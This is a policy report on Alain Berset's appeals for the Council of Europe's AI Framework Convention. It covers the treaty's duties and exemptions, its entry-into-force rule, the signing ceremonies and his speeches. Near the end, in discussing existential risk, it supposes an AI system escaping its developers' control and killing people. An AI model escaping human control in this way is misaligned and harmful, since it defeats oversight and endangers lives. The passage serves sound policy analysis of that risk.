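# Alain Berset's appeals to states to join the Council of Europe's AI treaty

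## The treaty, the Secretary General's role and the rule for entry into force

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention) is an international treaty about AI systems that can interfere with people's rights, democratic institutions or the courts. Its full title adds "and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law". The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, describes the Convention as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and some states outside Europe can also join. Alain Berset became the organisation's Secretary General, the head of its staff, later that month. He has urged governments to join in speeches, articles and signing ceremonies, but he cannot compel them to. On 23 October 2026 the Convention had 21 signatories and one ratification, according to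 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, and it was not in force.

### The Council of Europe and its Secretary General

Ten western European governments founded the Council of Europe in 1949, with its seat in Strasbourg. It is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights and the court that rules on breaches of it. People often mistake it for part of the European Union, partly because the European Council, an EU institution, has a similar name and partly because the two organisations share a flag. The design dates from 1955 and belonged to the Council of Europe before the EU adopted it, according to Le News in *Former Swiss president to head Council of Europe* (2024). All 27 EU states belong to the Council of Europe, according to its *Member States* page. The other 19 members, among them the United Kingdom,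 Norway, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine, are outside the EU. The distinction matters for the AI convention because the EU signed it in its own name, as a body separate from the Council of Europe's 46 member states.

Under the Council of Europe's founding Statute (Council of Europe, 1949), which still applies, the Committee of Ministers concludes conventions, and the Secretary General answers to it for the work of the staff. Each member state's foreign minister has a seat and one vote on the committee. The Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, elects the Secretary General for five years on the committee's recommendation. The Secretary General leads and represents the organisation and plans its programme and budget.

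The Secretary General is also the depositary of the Council of Europe's treaties. According to the Council's *About Treaties*, this means keeping the original texts, presiding when states sign or hand in their ratifications, and notifying the other governments. At a typical opening ceremony, according to the Council's *Practical Guide of the Treaty Office* (2020), the Secretary General makes a statement, and then each state's representative comes forward, shakes hands, hands over the document that authorises him or her to sign, signs, and shakes hands again. Press and public may attend. The role has little legal content, but it puts the Secretary General in front of an audience every time a state signs.

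The Secretary General has no means of compelling a government to act. In 1951 the Committee of Ministers resolved that every member would put each new convention before its competent authorities within a year, or within 18 months in exceptional circumstances. This rule would only have obliged states to consider ratification, and they never applied it, according to a report by the then Secretary General on the state of the organisation's conventions (Council of Europe, 2012). The committee had borrowed the idea from the International Labour Organization, whose conventions are acts of the organisation itself and place some duties even on members that have not ratified them. Council of Europe conventions draw their force solely from the consent of the states that ratify them, so a government can leave one unratified indefinitely without breaking any rule.

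Persuasion can still have some effect. According to the same report, the Committee of Ministers called on members to ratify several terrorism-related conventions the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001. One of these, on compensation for victims of violent crime, had stalled but then gained six signatures and 11 ratifications. But that appeal came from the governments' own ministers after a mass killing, so it is weak evidence for what a Secretary General can achieve alone in ordinary times.

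Berset was a member of the Swiss government from 2012 to 2023, where he ran the home affairs department, and was president of the Confederation in 2018 and 2023. The Parliamentary Assembly elected him Secretary General with 114 votes, against 85 for Indrek Saar of Estonia and 46 for Didier Reynders of Belgium, according to PACE's *Alain Berset elected Secretary General of the Council of Europe*. He took office on 18 September 2024. As Swiss president, he had signed the Reykjavik Declaration of May 2023. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report on the Convention (2024) lists that declaration among the political statements that inspired the negotiators.

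### The opening in Vilnius

Berset has promoted the Convention visibly, but it was launched under his predecessor as Secretary General, Marija Pejčinović Burić of Croatia. The Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, and the Convention opened for signature at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius, Lithuania, thirteen days before Berset took office.

The negotiations had included all 46 member states, the EU and 11 non-member states: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Uruguay and Argentina from the Americas, along with Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. Ten of them signed the treaty in Vilnius: seven member states (Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Norway, the Republic of Moldova, San Marino and the United Kingdom), Israel, the United States and the EU.

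Pejčinović Burić made the first appeal that day. In the Council of Europe's announcement, she said she hoped for many more signatures, "followed quickly by ratifications, so that the treaty can enter into force". Berset took over this appeal when he succeeded her. None of the ten signatories had ratified the treaty by then, which was not unusual given how much work follows a signature. EEAS's *The European Commission signs historic Council of Europe Framework Convention* explained that, for the EU, the European Commission still had to propose a formal decision to the member governments and the European Parliament had to consent.

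### What the parties must do

A "party" is a state that has agreed to be bound by the treaty and for which the treaty is in force. The treaty has 36 articles (Council of Europe, 2024), and most of its duties require each party to "adopt or maintain" measures towards some end. The word "maintain" allows a state to rely on laws it already has, such as those on data protection or discrimination, if they are adequate. Administrative measures can count too. The Convention is meant to make existing human rights obligations hold when an AI system takes or informs a decision, and it creates no new human rights. A country with well-developed law in these areas may therefore need to change rather little.

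Two general obligations come first. Parties must keep AI activities consistent with their human rights obligations, and they must seek to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers, the independence of judges and access to justice. Seven principles follow:

- human dignity and individual autonomy
- transparency and oversight, including ways to identify AI-generated content
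- accountability and responsibility for harm
- equality and non-discrimination
- privacy and the protection of personal data
- reliability
- safe innovation

The treaty's principles differ in how much they require. For the first five, parties "shall" adopt or maintain measures. On reliability, they must act "as appropriate". On safe innovation, the treaty only calls on them to enable, where appropriate, supervised environments for testing AI systems.

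The articles on remedies are more concrete. Suppose an AI system plays a substantial part in a decision to refuse someone a welfare benefit. If the system can significantly affect human rights, the party must have measures to document the system and its use, give the person access to enough information to contest the decision, and let them complain to a competent authority. The party must also seek to ensure, as the context requires, that people know when they are dealing with a machine. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report gives chatbots on government websites as an example. It also leaves each party to judge what counts as a "significant" effect, so the same system could trigger these duties in one country but not in another.

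Article 16 requires parties to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must cover a system's whole life, from design to retirement, take account of how severe and probable the harm is, and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must also involve the people whose rights are at stake and require testing before first use. The Convention itself bans no application of AI, but each party must assess for itself whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. The Council of Europe has also developed HUDERIA, a method that parties may use to assess risks. It is not binding, as the organisation's director Hanne Juncher explained in a speech, *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Juncher, 2024).

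Each party must have at least one independent body with the powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance with the Convention. The parties also meet in a Conference of the Parties, which the Secretary General convenes. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can recommend how to interpret or apply the text, but its recommendations are not binding. Parties must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The Convention sets up no court of its own and prescribes no penalties.

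### National security and private companies

Two provisions in Article 3 limit these duties considerably. Under one, a party need not apply the Convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", whether carried out by a state agency or a contractor. These activities must still comply with other international law, including human rights treaties, and respect the party's democratic institutions. The Convention covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. So if an intelligence service and a police force use the same face recognition system, the Convention may cover only the police force's use. Since the text does not specify who decides what counts as national security, each party will in practice decide first. The treaty entirely excludes national defence, which is outside the Council of Europe's remit under its Statute. It also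 excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with rights.

The other provision, Article 3(1)(b), concerns companies. Parties must apply the Convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, such as a firm that runs a benefits system under contract. For all other private activity they must, at least on paper, "address risks and impacts", but they can choose how. A party may apply the Convention's principles and obligations to companies directly, or it may take "other appropriate measures", which can include voluntary ones, according to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report. Critics consider this freedom a weakness, though the drafters expected parties that choose other measures to develop their approach over time.

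When it signs or ratifies, each party must declare whether it will apply the Convention's principles and obligations to private actors or take other appropriate measures. It can amend the declaration later. The Dutch Treaty Database listed three such declarations on 23 October 2026. Norway declared on the first day of signing, in Vilnius, that it would apply the principles and obligations to private actors. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures. The EU will apply the principles and obligations through its AI Act, adopted in 2024. The remaining 18 signatories had not declared a choice and may wait until ratification, so it was still unclear how far the Convention would reach into their private sectors.

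### From signature to entry into force

A state that signs a treaty expresses its interest in the treaty and its intention to become a party, but isn't bound by the treaty's duties. It has one obligation, which is listed in the Council of Europe's treaty glossary and comes from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties: it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose unless it has made clear that it will not join. The state agrees to be bound later, through ratification, when its government deposits a formal document with the Secretary General, usually after a vote in parliament. Some states call this step acceptance or approval, with the same effect.

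Even a state that has ratified owes nothing under the Convention until it enters into force. Article 30 of the text sets the conditions:

1. Five signatories must ratify.
2. At least three of the five must be member states of the Council of Europe.
3. Three months must then pass.
4. The Convention enters into force on the first day of the following month.

At least three of the five ratifications must come from Council of Europe member states. If the EU, the United States, Canada and Japan all ratified, they and Norway would make five, but the Convention would still not enter into force, because Norway is the only member state among them. Two more member states would have to ratify. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, even though all 27 of its states belong to the Council of Europe.

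If the fifth ratification arrives on 10 December 2026 and three of the five come from member states, the three-month waiting period ends on 10 March 2027 and the Convention enters into force on 1 April 2027. A fifth ratification on 30 December would give the same date, while one on 4 January 2027 would delay it to 1 May. A signatory that ratifies after the Convention has entered into force has the same waiting period, counted from the date it deposits its ratification.

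The rule also limits whom Berset can usefully ask to join. For now, only 58 potential parties can sign the Convention: the 46 member states, the 11 other states that helped to negotiate it, and the EU. The organisation nevertheless presents it as open to countries from all over the world. Other states, such as Brazil and India, would need an invitation from the Committee of Ministers. The committee cannot issue one until the Convention is in force, and it needs the unanimous consent of the existing parties to do so.

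## The Paris signing of February 2025 and the other ceremonies

Eleven states have signed the Convention since Berset took office. Canada and Japan signed together in Paris on 11 February 2025. The other nine signed one at a time, eight of them in Strasbourg and one in Skopje. Berset opened the ceremony in Skopje and attended at least two others, but the Council of Europe did not mention him in connection with several signings.

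### Canada and Japan in Paris

The Paris ceremony took place alongside the AI Action Summit, which France hosted on 10 and 11 February. The Council of Europe held the signing at its Paris office and paired it with a workshop on African engagement in AI governance, as announced in its *2025 AI Action Summit* (2025). The Council's programme, *African engagement in global AI governance* (2025), scheduled the signing from 13:00 to 13:30. Berset was then due to open the two-hour workshop with a five-minute speech, followed by Hisashi Matsumoto, Japan's parliamentary vice-minister for foreign affairs. The panel was to include ministers from Egypt and Madagascar, a Tanzanian member of parliament and, by video link, a senior Moroccan official.

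One stated aim of the workshop was to encourage African countries to join the Convention. None could sign that day because they had not taken part in the negotiations and would have to wait until the Convention was in force.

Berset was probably at the signing, since the Secretary General normally presides and he was due to speak in the same building at 13:30, but it is unclear what he said or did there. The Council of Europe (2025) did not mention him in its report of the ceremony or name the people who signed for Canada and Japan.

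The two signatures mattered mainly because the Council of Europe presents the Convention as a global treaty. Of the 11 earlier signatories, eight were Council of Europe member states and one was the EU. Only Israel and the United States were from outside Europe, so Canada and Japan doubled the number of non-European signatories. Their signatures also meant that all four G7 countries outside the EU had signed, since the United States and the United Kingdom had done so earlier. The other three G7 countries, France, Germany and Italy, had not signed separately from the EU.

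Canada planned to make AI a core theme of its 2025 G7 presidency, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its foreign minister, Mélanie Joly, said the treaty would strengthen cooperation on AI, including in developing countries. Ginette Petitpas Taylor, the minister responsible for the federal public service, linked the treaty to a forthcoming strategy for the government's own use of AI. The government had consulted the provinces and territories and sought views from Indigenous partners, experts and the public. It gave no date for ratification.

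Japan had been an observer since negotiations on the treaty began in April 2022, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *人工知能と人権、民主主義及び法の支配に関する欧州評議会枠組条約（仮称）* (2025). The ministry's summary, published two months after the signing, described the two ways a party can deal with private companies but did not indicate which one Japan would choose.

Neither country can do much to bring the Convention into force, because at least three of the four ratifications it still needs must come from member states.

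### The declaration that Washington and London refused

The summit produced its own declaration, which was not legally binding. Sixty-one signatories, including China, France, Germany and India, agreed that AI should be open, inclusive, ethical, safe and trustworthy. Dawn's *UK, US refuse to sign AI declaration* (2025), citing the BBC, reported that the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. Both had signed the Convention in Vilnius five months earlier.

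Signing the Convention had not bound either government to its duties, because neither had ratified it. The declaration they refused had no legal force, but it covered more subjects than the Convention, including commitments on bridging digital divides and on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals (CNW, 2025). A government could therefore object to parts of the declaration and still support the Convention.

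That is the more likely interpretation of the British refusal, since Keir Starmer's government made both decisions. His office said it could not agree to every part of the declaration but did not say which parts it disagreed with.

The American refusal is a worse sign for the Convention. The Biden administration had signed the treaty, but by February 2025 Donald Trump was president. His vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and that policies for growth should come before safety. In the remarks Dawn reported, he did not mention the Convention. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) still lists the United States as a signatory, but one administration's signature is poor evidence that the next will seek approval for ratification.

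### The nine other signings

The table lists the remaining signatures under Berset. The last column counts all signatories up to each date, including the EU. There were no signatures after Albania's as of 23 October 2026.

| Date | State | Who signed | Berset's reported part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | Montenegro | Ervin Ibrahimović, foreign minister | Attended | 11 |
| 27 February 2025 | Liechtenstein | Not named | None | 14 |
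| 27 March 2025 | Switzerland | Albert Rösti, communications minister | Ceremony in his calendar | 15 |
| 15 May 2025 | Ukraine | Oleksandr Borniakov, deputy digital minister | None | 16 |
| 2 September 2025 | Uruguay | Enrique Loedel Soca, ambassador to France | None; his deputy attended | 17 |
| 9 December 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina | Sevlid Hurtić, human rights minister | None | 18 |
| 27 January 2026 | Armenia | Ararat Mirzoyan, foreign minister | Met Mirzoyan and thanked Armenia | 19 |
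| 8 May 2026 | North Macedonia | Igor Filkov, justice minister | Opened the ceremony and spoke | 20 |
| 15 June 2026 | Albania | Toni Gogu, justice minister | Met Gogu, who signed during the meeting | 21 |

Berset had his most visible role in Skopje, on the second day of an official visit to North Macedonia. According to the Council of Europe, he told the audience that growing support for the Convention "shows that states are coming together around common principles", and he described the treaty as a shared responsibility to keep innovation in line with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. None of the organisation's other announcements of these signings quotes him. In the published remarks he welcomed the signature but did not ask other states to sign or North Macedonia to ratify. His predecessor had asked for both signatures and ratifications in Vilnius.

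The state news agency MIA reported in *North Macedonia signs CoE Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Filkov and Berset had both signed the treaty. The Council of Europe, which is not itself joining the treaty, named only Filkov as a signatory.

The Council of Europe reported that Berset was present in Strasbourg when Montenegro became the first state to sign the AI treaty during his term. Gogu signed it for Albania during a meeting with Berset, but also signed two other treaties that day. The Albanian government (2026) gave most prominence to the one that sets up a commission to handle claims for damage from Russia's war against Ukraine. The other protects the independence of lawyers.

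Armenia's foreign minister, Mirzoyan, also met Berset on the day he signed the treaty. Berset thanked Armenia for joining efforts at international cooperation, according to the Armenian foreign ministry's *Signing of the Convention on the Protection of Human Rights* (2026). Mirzoyan wrote in a post, quoted in Report's *Armenia signs CoE's AI convention*, that they also discussed relations in the South Caucasus. Berset may well have attended the signing, but neither account confirms it.

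The best evidence that Berset attended Switzerland's signing is an entry in the Secretary General's calendar, Council of Europe's *Signature ceremony and Meeting with Mr Albert Rösti* (2025), which set aside half an hour for the ceremony and the meeting. The Council of Europe's later notice (2025) covered Rösti's visit without mentioning Berset. Liechtenstein signed during a visit by its prime minister, Daniel Risch, according to the Council of Europe (2025). The Principality of Liechtenstein had announced that Berset and Risch were due to present a book about Europe together in Strasbourg at the end of that month, so the two men probably met, but that does not show that Berset attended the signing.

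Three ceremonies seem to have gone ahead without Berset. Ukraine's deputy minister signed in Strasbourg during EuroDIG, an annual conference on internet governance, according to Odessa Journal's *Ukraine has signed an international convention on AI* (2025). The Council of Europe did not mention Berset taking part in its report on that signing (2025) or in its report on Bosnia and Herzegovina's (2025). Uruguay, the first Latin American signatory, signed in the presence of Berset's deputy, Bjørn Berge (Council of Europe, 2025).

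Berset's presence or absence at a ceremony is weak evidence of whether he persuaded a government to sign, because governments have usually decided well beforehand. President Luis Lacalle Pou authorised Uruguay's ambassador to sign (Presidency of Uruguay, 2025) before leaving office on 1 March 2025, six months before the ceremony. North Macedonia's signature was public knowledge on 5 May 2026, two days before Berset's visit began (Council of Europe, 2026). A visit from the Secretary General can give a government a convenient date for signing, and he may have pressed the case in private beforehand, but the public accounts of the ceremonies do not show that he changed a government's mind.

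### What Norway and Ukraine declared about companies

Norway and Ukraine are the only states that have said how they will deal with private companies, and they chose differently. Norway committed, in a one-sentence declaration to the Council of Europe, to applying Chapters II to VI of the Convention to private actors. Those chapters contain the general obligations, the principles, and the rules on remedies, risk management and implementation.

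A Norwegian bank might refuse loans using an AI system that can significantly affect human rights. Once the Convention binds Norway, the government must have measures that give a rejected customer enough information to contest the decision and somewhere to complain. The same would apply if a public office used such a system to refuse someone a benefit.

Ukraine instead promised "other appropriate measures" without naming any. It could pass a law for its own banks, issue guidance or rely on a voluntary code, provided the result is consistent with the treaty's object and purpose. Until Ukraine sets out its measures, it is unclear whether a customer in Kyiv will have the same protection as one in Oslo or much less.

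In a second declaration, Ukraine stated that the Convention will not apply in the areas under Russian occupation until Russia's aggression has completely ended, Ukraine has regained control of its border and constitutional order has returned to those areas. This spares Ukraine from answering for the use of AI in places where it cannot enforce its laws.

### The 21 signatories and what they have promised

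Albania's signature brought the total to 21, as the Council of Europe (2026) confirmed. The signatories are:

- fifteen member states: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom
- five other states: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay
- the European Union

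All fifteen member states on the list are outside the EU. Four of the Council of Europe's non-EU members have not signed: Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye. Of the 11 non-member states that helped to negotiate the text, six are missing: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru. Apart from the EU's 27 states, that leaves Berset ten governments to ask for a signature before the Convention enters into force. The Convention can enter into force without them, since the fifteen member states that have signed could supply the missing ratifications several times over.

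Politically, a signature is a public promise about the direction of policy. The Swiss government said in *Switzerland signs Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that by signing it was reaffirming its commitment to responsible AI in accordance with fundamental rights. Armenia's foreign ministry expected its signature to help it develop its own legal framework with foreign partners. Opposition parties, campaigners and other governments can quote such statements against a government that later does the opposite, but they cannot enforce them, so a government that signs and then does nothing risks only embarrassment.

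Bosnia and Herzegovina's government approved the signing in 2025 and told the human rights ministry to send the foreign ministry the papers needed to start ratification afterwards, according to the government's *Councill of Ministers of Bosnia and Herzegovina Holds Its 81 Session* (2025). The country had still not ratified the treaty ten months after Hurtić signed. The seven member states that signed in Vilnius had not ratified it either, more than two years after signing.

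## His argument for joining, in New York, Davos and TIME

At the signing ceremonies, Berset mostly welcomed decisions that governments had already made. He argued for the treaty elsewhere, mainly in a short speech at UN headquarters in New York, a longer one in Davos in January 2026 and an article in TIME magazine in mid-2026. He made his clearest request in Davos, where he asked one country, Switzerland, to ratify the treaty.

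### New York: technology and rights since 1950

Berset gave the New York speech in the Delegates Dining Room at UN headquarters. The published text is undated, but he probably spoke at Digital@UNGA, which the International Telecommunication Union and the UN Development Programme hosted on 23 September 2025. His remark that three years had passed since the winter of 2022 also suggests 2025.

In the speech, Berset paired moments in the history of computing with moments in the history of rights. In 1950 Alan Turing asked whether machines can think, and weeks later European states agreed on the European Convention on Human Rights in Rome. In 1989 the Iron Curtain fell while a scientist at CERN was sketching the World Wide Web. In 2022 ChatGPT appeared and Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Berset put both in the same winter, but the invasion came nine months before ChatGPT. Since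 then, he said, technology has kept moving while rights and trust take "one step forward, two steps back".

Berset named only general harms, such as lies, crime and division, and he thought AI could also help to fight them. He mentioned the Convention once, as an example of the tools already available, calling it "the first treaty of its kind, open to the world". He called for "a human-rights revolution" but did not ask any government to sign or ratify. Most of the governments represented at the UN could not yet have done so.

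Berset often says in his speeches that outrage "cannot be the business model of democracy". He had used the line in June 2025 at a hackathon on hate speech and democracy in Strasbourg, according to the Council of Europe's *Opening Ceremony*. He was answering JD Vance, who by Berset's account had said that a democracy was perhaps not strong to begin with if a few hundred thousand euros of digital advertising could break it. Berset replied that outrage gets clicks and clicks bring profit, so the most extreme voices rise to the top. This argument is about how online platforms make money, but the Convention has no specific rule on how platforms rank what people see.

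### Davos: a race to the bottom

Berset gave the Davos speech on 20 January 2026, during the World Economic Forum, at a lunch hosted by Digitalswitzerland, an association that promotes digital technology in Switzerland. He greeted the association's president, a government minister and the director of OFCOM, the Swiss communications office. OFCOM is part of the department run by Albert Rösti, who had signed the Convention for Switzerland ten months earlier.

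In *Digitalswitzerland WEF 2026 lunch event*, Berset (2026) said a common view in Davos a year earlier was that Europe led the race to regulate AI, the United States and China led the race to build it, and the two could coexist. Since then, he said, people had begun to question Europe's AI rules and debate simplifying them, and some of those who helped shape the rules faced sanctions. He did not name those people or the government that imposed the sanctions. He said regulation was not collapsing, but he feared "a race to the bottom", in which governments treat safeguards as friction and compete by lowering standards.

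He did not explain how such a race works, but the usual reasoning is that a government afraid of losing AI companies to a neighbour with looser rules has a reason to loosen its own. The neighbour then has the same reason, and both end up with weaker safeguards than either wanted. A treaty can stop this if it sets a minimum that everyone keeps to.

That only works if the governments in the race join. Berset named the United States and China as leaders in building AI, but the United States has not ratified the Convention and China cannot sign it yet. For now, the Convention could at most restrain competition among a group of mainly European states. That might still be worthwhile, since the loosening that worried Berset in Davos was happening in Europe.

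#### The harms he named

Berset spent much of the speech on fabricated images. AI-generated videos showed Venezuelans celebrating events that never happened, and images circulated of children in Greenland waving American flags. In Iran, he said, the protests and the repression were real, but people questioned the facts almost at once. He concluded that the difficulty today is knowing what to believe.

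He then said AI systems that "undress women and children digitally" remove consent and normalise abuse at scale. He also warned about bias, election disinformation, and pupils and students who leave their homework and essays to AI. He claimed, without citing evidence, that literacy and critical thinking were already declining as a result.

The Convention would address these harms unevenly. It requires parties to have measures, where appropriate, for identifying AI-generated content, which could help with fabricated images. But this requirement binds only parties, and neither Iran nor Venezuela can sign at present. A party whose intelligence service produced such images could claim the national security exemption. The undressing tools are mostly private products, so a victim's protection under the treaty would depend on how her country chose to deal with companies. On homework, the Convention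 does little more than call on parties to promote digital literacy.

#### Why he thinks the treaty can work

In Davos, Berset presented the Convention as "binding, but flexible". Parties have flexibility in how they carry out their duties. According to Berset, the treaty does not try to slow innovation or predict every future use of AI. It covers a system's whole life because developers often introduce risks early. Countries with different legal systems, cultures and resources can all apply it.

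He said that close to twenty states and the EU had signed. The exact number of states was 17. He called the treaty binding without mentioning that none of the signatories had ratified it and that it therefore did not yet bind any of them.

Berset cited the Convention on Cybercrime as a precedent. He said it showed that the Council of Europe had recognised early on that digital power without rules would undermine trust and security. He dated the convention to fifteen years earlier, but it opened for signature in November 2001, more than 24 years before the speech.

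The comparison somewhat supports his case. The cybercrime treaty also needed five ratifications, three of them from member states, and it entered into force in July 2004, 31 months after opening for signature. To match that, the AI Convention would have to enter into force in April 2027, so it would need its four missing ratifications by the end of December 2026. That is unlikely, but a delay of a year would be excusable.

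The comparison is weaker on what a government gains by joining. Parties to the cybercrime treaty must criminalise acts such as breaking into a computer, and must help each other investigate them. Police who need evidence stored abroad therefore benefit directly when another country joins. The AI Convention is mostly about how each party governs AI at home. Its parties will exchange information, but a government loses much less by staying out of it than by staying out of the cybercrime treaty.

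#### The request to Switzerland

Berset made his one explicit request near the end: "We look forward to Switzerland's ratification of the AI Convention." The request was mild, with no deadline and no reason for Switzerland to hurry. He had first complimented the country, noting that a Swiss ambassador, Thomas Schneider, chaired the committee that negotiated the treaty, and praising Switzerland's "pragmatic, sector-specific approach" and its work with the university ETH Zurich on assessing AI risks.

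Switzerland was nevertheless a sensible country to ask. Its ratification would count towards both the five the treaty needed and the three that had to come from Council of Europe members, and Berset had once sat in its government. But the government was already working towards ratification, and a speech in January was unlikely to change its timetable. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Council signed Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that when Switzerland signed, it said its authorities would prepare changes to the law and other measures by the end of 2026.

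Berset made no similar request to the other signatories, but he ended with a general appeal. He said that "if states do not shape AI, AI will shape states", that no country can manage AI alone, and that companies "cannot stand aside".

### The article in TIME

Berset wrote the TIME article, *How to Govern AI in a World in Rupture*, for a general international readership. "Rupture" was a word he used often in 2026. In *Democratic Security after the Rupture*, a speech in Oxford that April, he recalled lecturing there on a "fractured world" as Swiss president and said the fracture had since become a rupture. When he took office, he had expected to work on repairing the international legal order.

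In May he gave the foreign ministers of the 46 member states an annual report with "times of rupture" in its title. It called for a legal and democratic framework for European security, according to Digital Watch's *Council of Europe highlights role of democracy and AI governance in security* (2026).

The Council of Europe reproduced three passages from the article in a leaflet promoting the Convention. In one, Berset calls the rise of AI a test of "democratic security", by which he means security built on rights, institutions and law. In another, he writes that laws on AI must also cover systems that do not exist yet. In the third, he warns that a world unable to agree on rules will hand AI to "those who answer to no one". This worry about unaccountable power is broader than the one about fake images he described in Davos.

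Berset does not ask states to sign or ratify in any of the three passages, and the leaflet contains no such request either. The leaflet describes "a global framework in place" and lists "implementation" as the next step, although it also lists only one ratification. Legally, four more ratifications had to come first. The leaflet's claim that all G7 members have signed counts the EU's signature as covering France, Germany and Italy.

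Berset gave a lighter version of his message to young people at another Strasbourg hackathon in June 2026. He asked them what the internet would look like in 2036 and offered four answers: a playground for trolls and bots, whatever the platforms want, something nobody can imagine yet, or "a democracy, if we build it". According to the Council of Europe's *Opening of the Hackathon and No Hate Speech Week*, he said the first three were predictions and only the last was a choice. The audience preferred the third answer. He took this as a sign of hope, according to the Council's *Announcement of the Hackathon winner and closing remarks by the Secretary General*.

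### Other appeals

Berset's deputy, Bjørn Berge, has been more direct. In *AI Standards Summit Opening Plenary*, a speech in Seoul on 2 December 2025, he said the Council of Europe encouraged all states to "sign and ratify" the Convention. The summit was about technical standards, the detailed specifications that bodies such as ISO write for industry. Berge argued that the treaty supplies the legal principles and the standards bodies can supply the operational detail. He gave the example of deepfake videos aimed at politicians, including President Maia Sandu, in Moldova's parliamentary elections.

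He also stressed that the treaty is open to states outside the Council of Europe, and listed the United States, Canada, Japan and Uruguay as signatories. But South Korea, where he was speaking, could not yet sign it.

The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) made a more precise appeal. It urged member and observer states to sign and ratify the Convention so that it could enter into force quickly, and addressed other states separately.

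AI is a fairly small part of what Berset talks about. He published about 100 speeches between September 2024 and July 2026, and only the Davos speech has AI in its title. Titles are a poor guide to content, though, and he may have raised the treaty in other speeches. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that he would speak about democratic security and international law at the Paris Peace Forum of November 2026. Its notice quoted him on "interference amplified by artificial intelligence" but did not mention the Convention.

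In October 2026 the Council of Europe signed a cooperation agreement with Microsoft in Strasbourg (Daws, 2026, *Council of Europe and Microsoft sign AI cooperation agreement*). The Council of Europe (2026) said the agreement would promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and published a photograph of Berset with Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. The agreement fits Berset's view that companies must take part. But companies cannot join the Convention, so the agreement does not bring its entry into force any closer.

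### Objections to the treaty

Berset's argument depends on the Convention being strong enough to maintain standards. The main reason to doubt this is the freedom it leaves states in how they deal with private companies. Switzerland is a good test because Berset presented it as a model. Three weeks after Berset's Davos speech, Rösti chaired a meeting on how to implement the treaty. It focused on voluntary commitments by individual industries, codes of ethics and standards, according to the Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026). In July, Rösti said that international governance of AI was positive if it was "minimal", according to SWI swissinfo.ch's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026).

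An industry can write a voluntary code quickly, and firms may be readier to follow rules they helped to draft. But a firm can also drop the code when a competitor gains by ignoring it, and Berset fears the same competitive pressure will make governments lower their standards. The drafters reply that parties should develop their approach over time, and Switzerland also plans some changes to its law. Berset answers that flexibility lets very different countries join. That is probably true, but a party with binding rules could then compete for the same AI company as a party with a voluntary code, and both might comply with the treaty.

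The national security exemption fits poorly with his claim that AI is a test of democratic security. Governments could use AI for surveillance or to influence opinion abroad, and describe both as protecting national security. Berset did not discuss the exemption in New York or Davos. The treaty partly addresses this problem because human rights law still applies to such activities, but the Strasbourg court has no jurisdiction over the United States, Canada and Japan, so the exemption matters more for them.

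The duties are also worded very generally. Berset sees this as a strength, because a law that names today's products will soon be out of date. But the general wording also lets a government do very little and still argue that its measures were "appropriate". Schneider came close to answering this at the WSIS Forum, a UN meeting on digital policy, where he said that good governance needs concrete mechanisms as well as sound legal principles, according to the Council of Europe's *Ambassador Thomas Schneider highlights practical implementation of AI governance* (2026).

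HUDERIA is the Council of Europe's main attempt at such a mechanism. Berge said in Seoul that the organisation had added a more detailed model to it in 2025, with guidance on assessing risks and overseeing systems. Ministries that want to comply therefore have instructions to follow, but HUDERIA is voluntary, so it has less effect on those that don't.

Another objection is that the treaty addresses the wrong danger, or at least not the largest one. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, also published in TIME, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) treat AI as a threat on the scale of nuclear weapons and infectious diseases, and call for the world to govern it accordingly. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü once led the organisation that inspects chemical plants under the ban on chemical weapons.

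The Convention has nothing like those inspections. Parties report on themselves, and the treaty sets no common limit on how capable an AI system may become. A system that escaped its developers' control and killed people would plainly violate human rights, so a party should consider that risk under Article 16. But the treaty largely excludes research on systems not yet available for use, and a developer could lose control of a system at that stage.

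Berset has said little about this. In Davos he quoted Stephen Hawking's remark that powerful AI could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, then immediately returned to the politics of regulation. His statement in TIME that laws must cover future AI is more relevant, but a law could cover a future system without making it possible to stop that system.

Governments that agree a treaty on rights can also agree one on catastrophic risks, but they may not want both. In November 2026 the Swiss government opposed a parliamentary motion for international rules on severe AI risks, though it shared some of the concerns behind it, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

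## The European Union's ratification and those still missing

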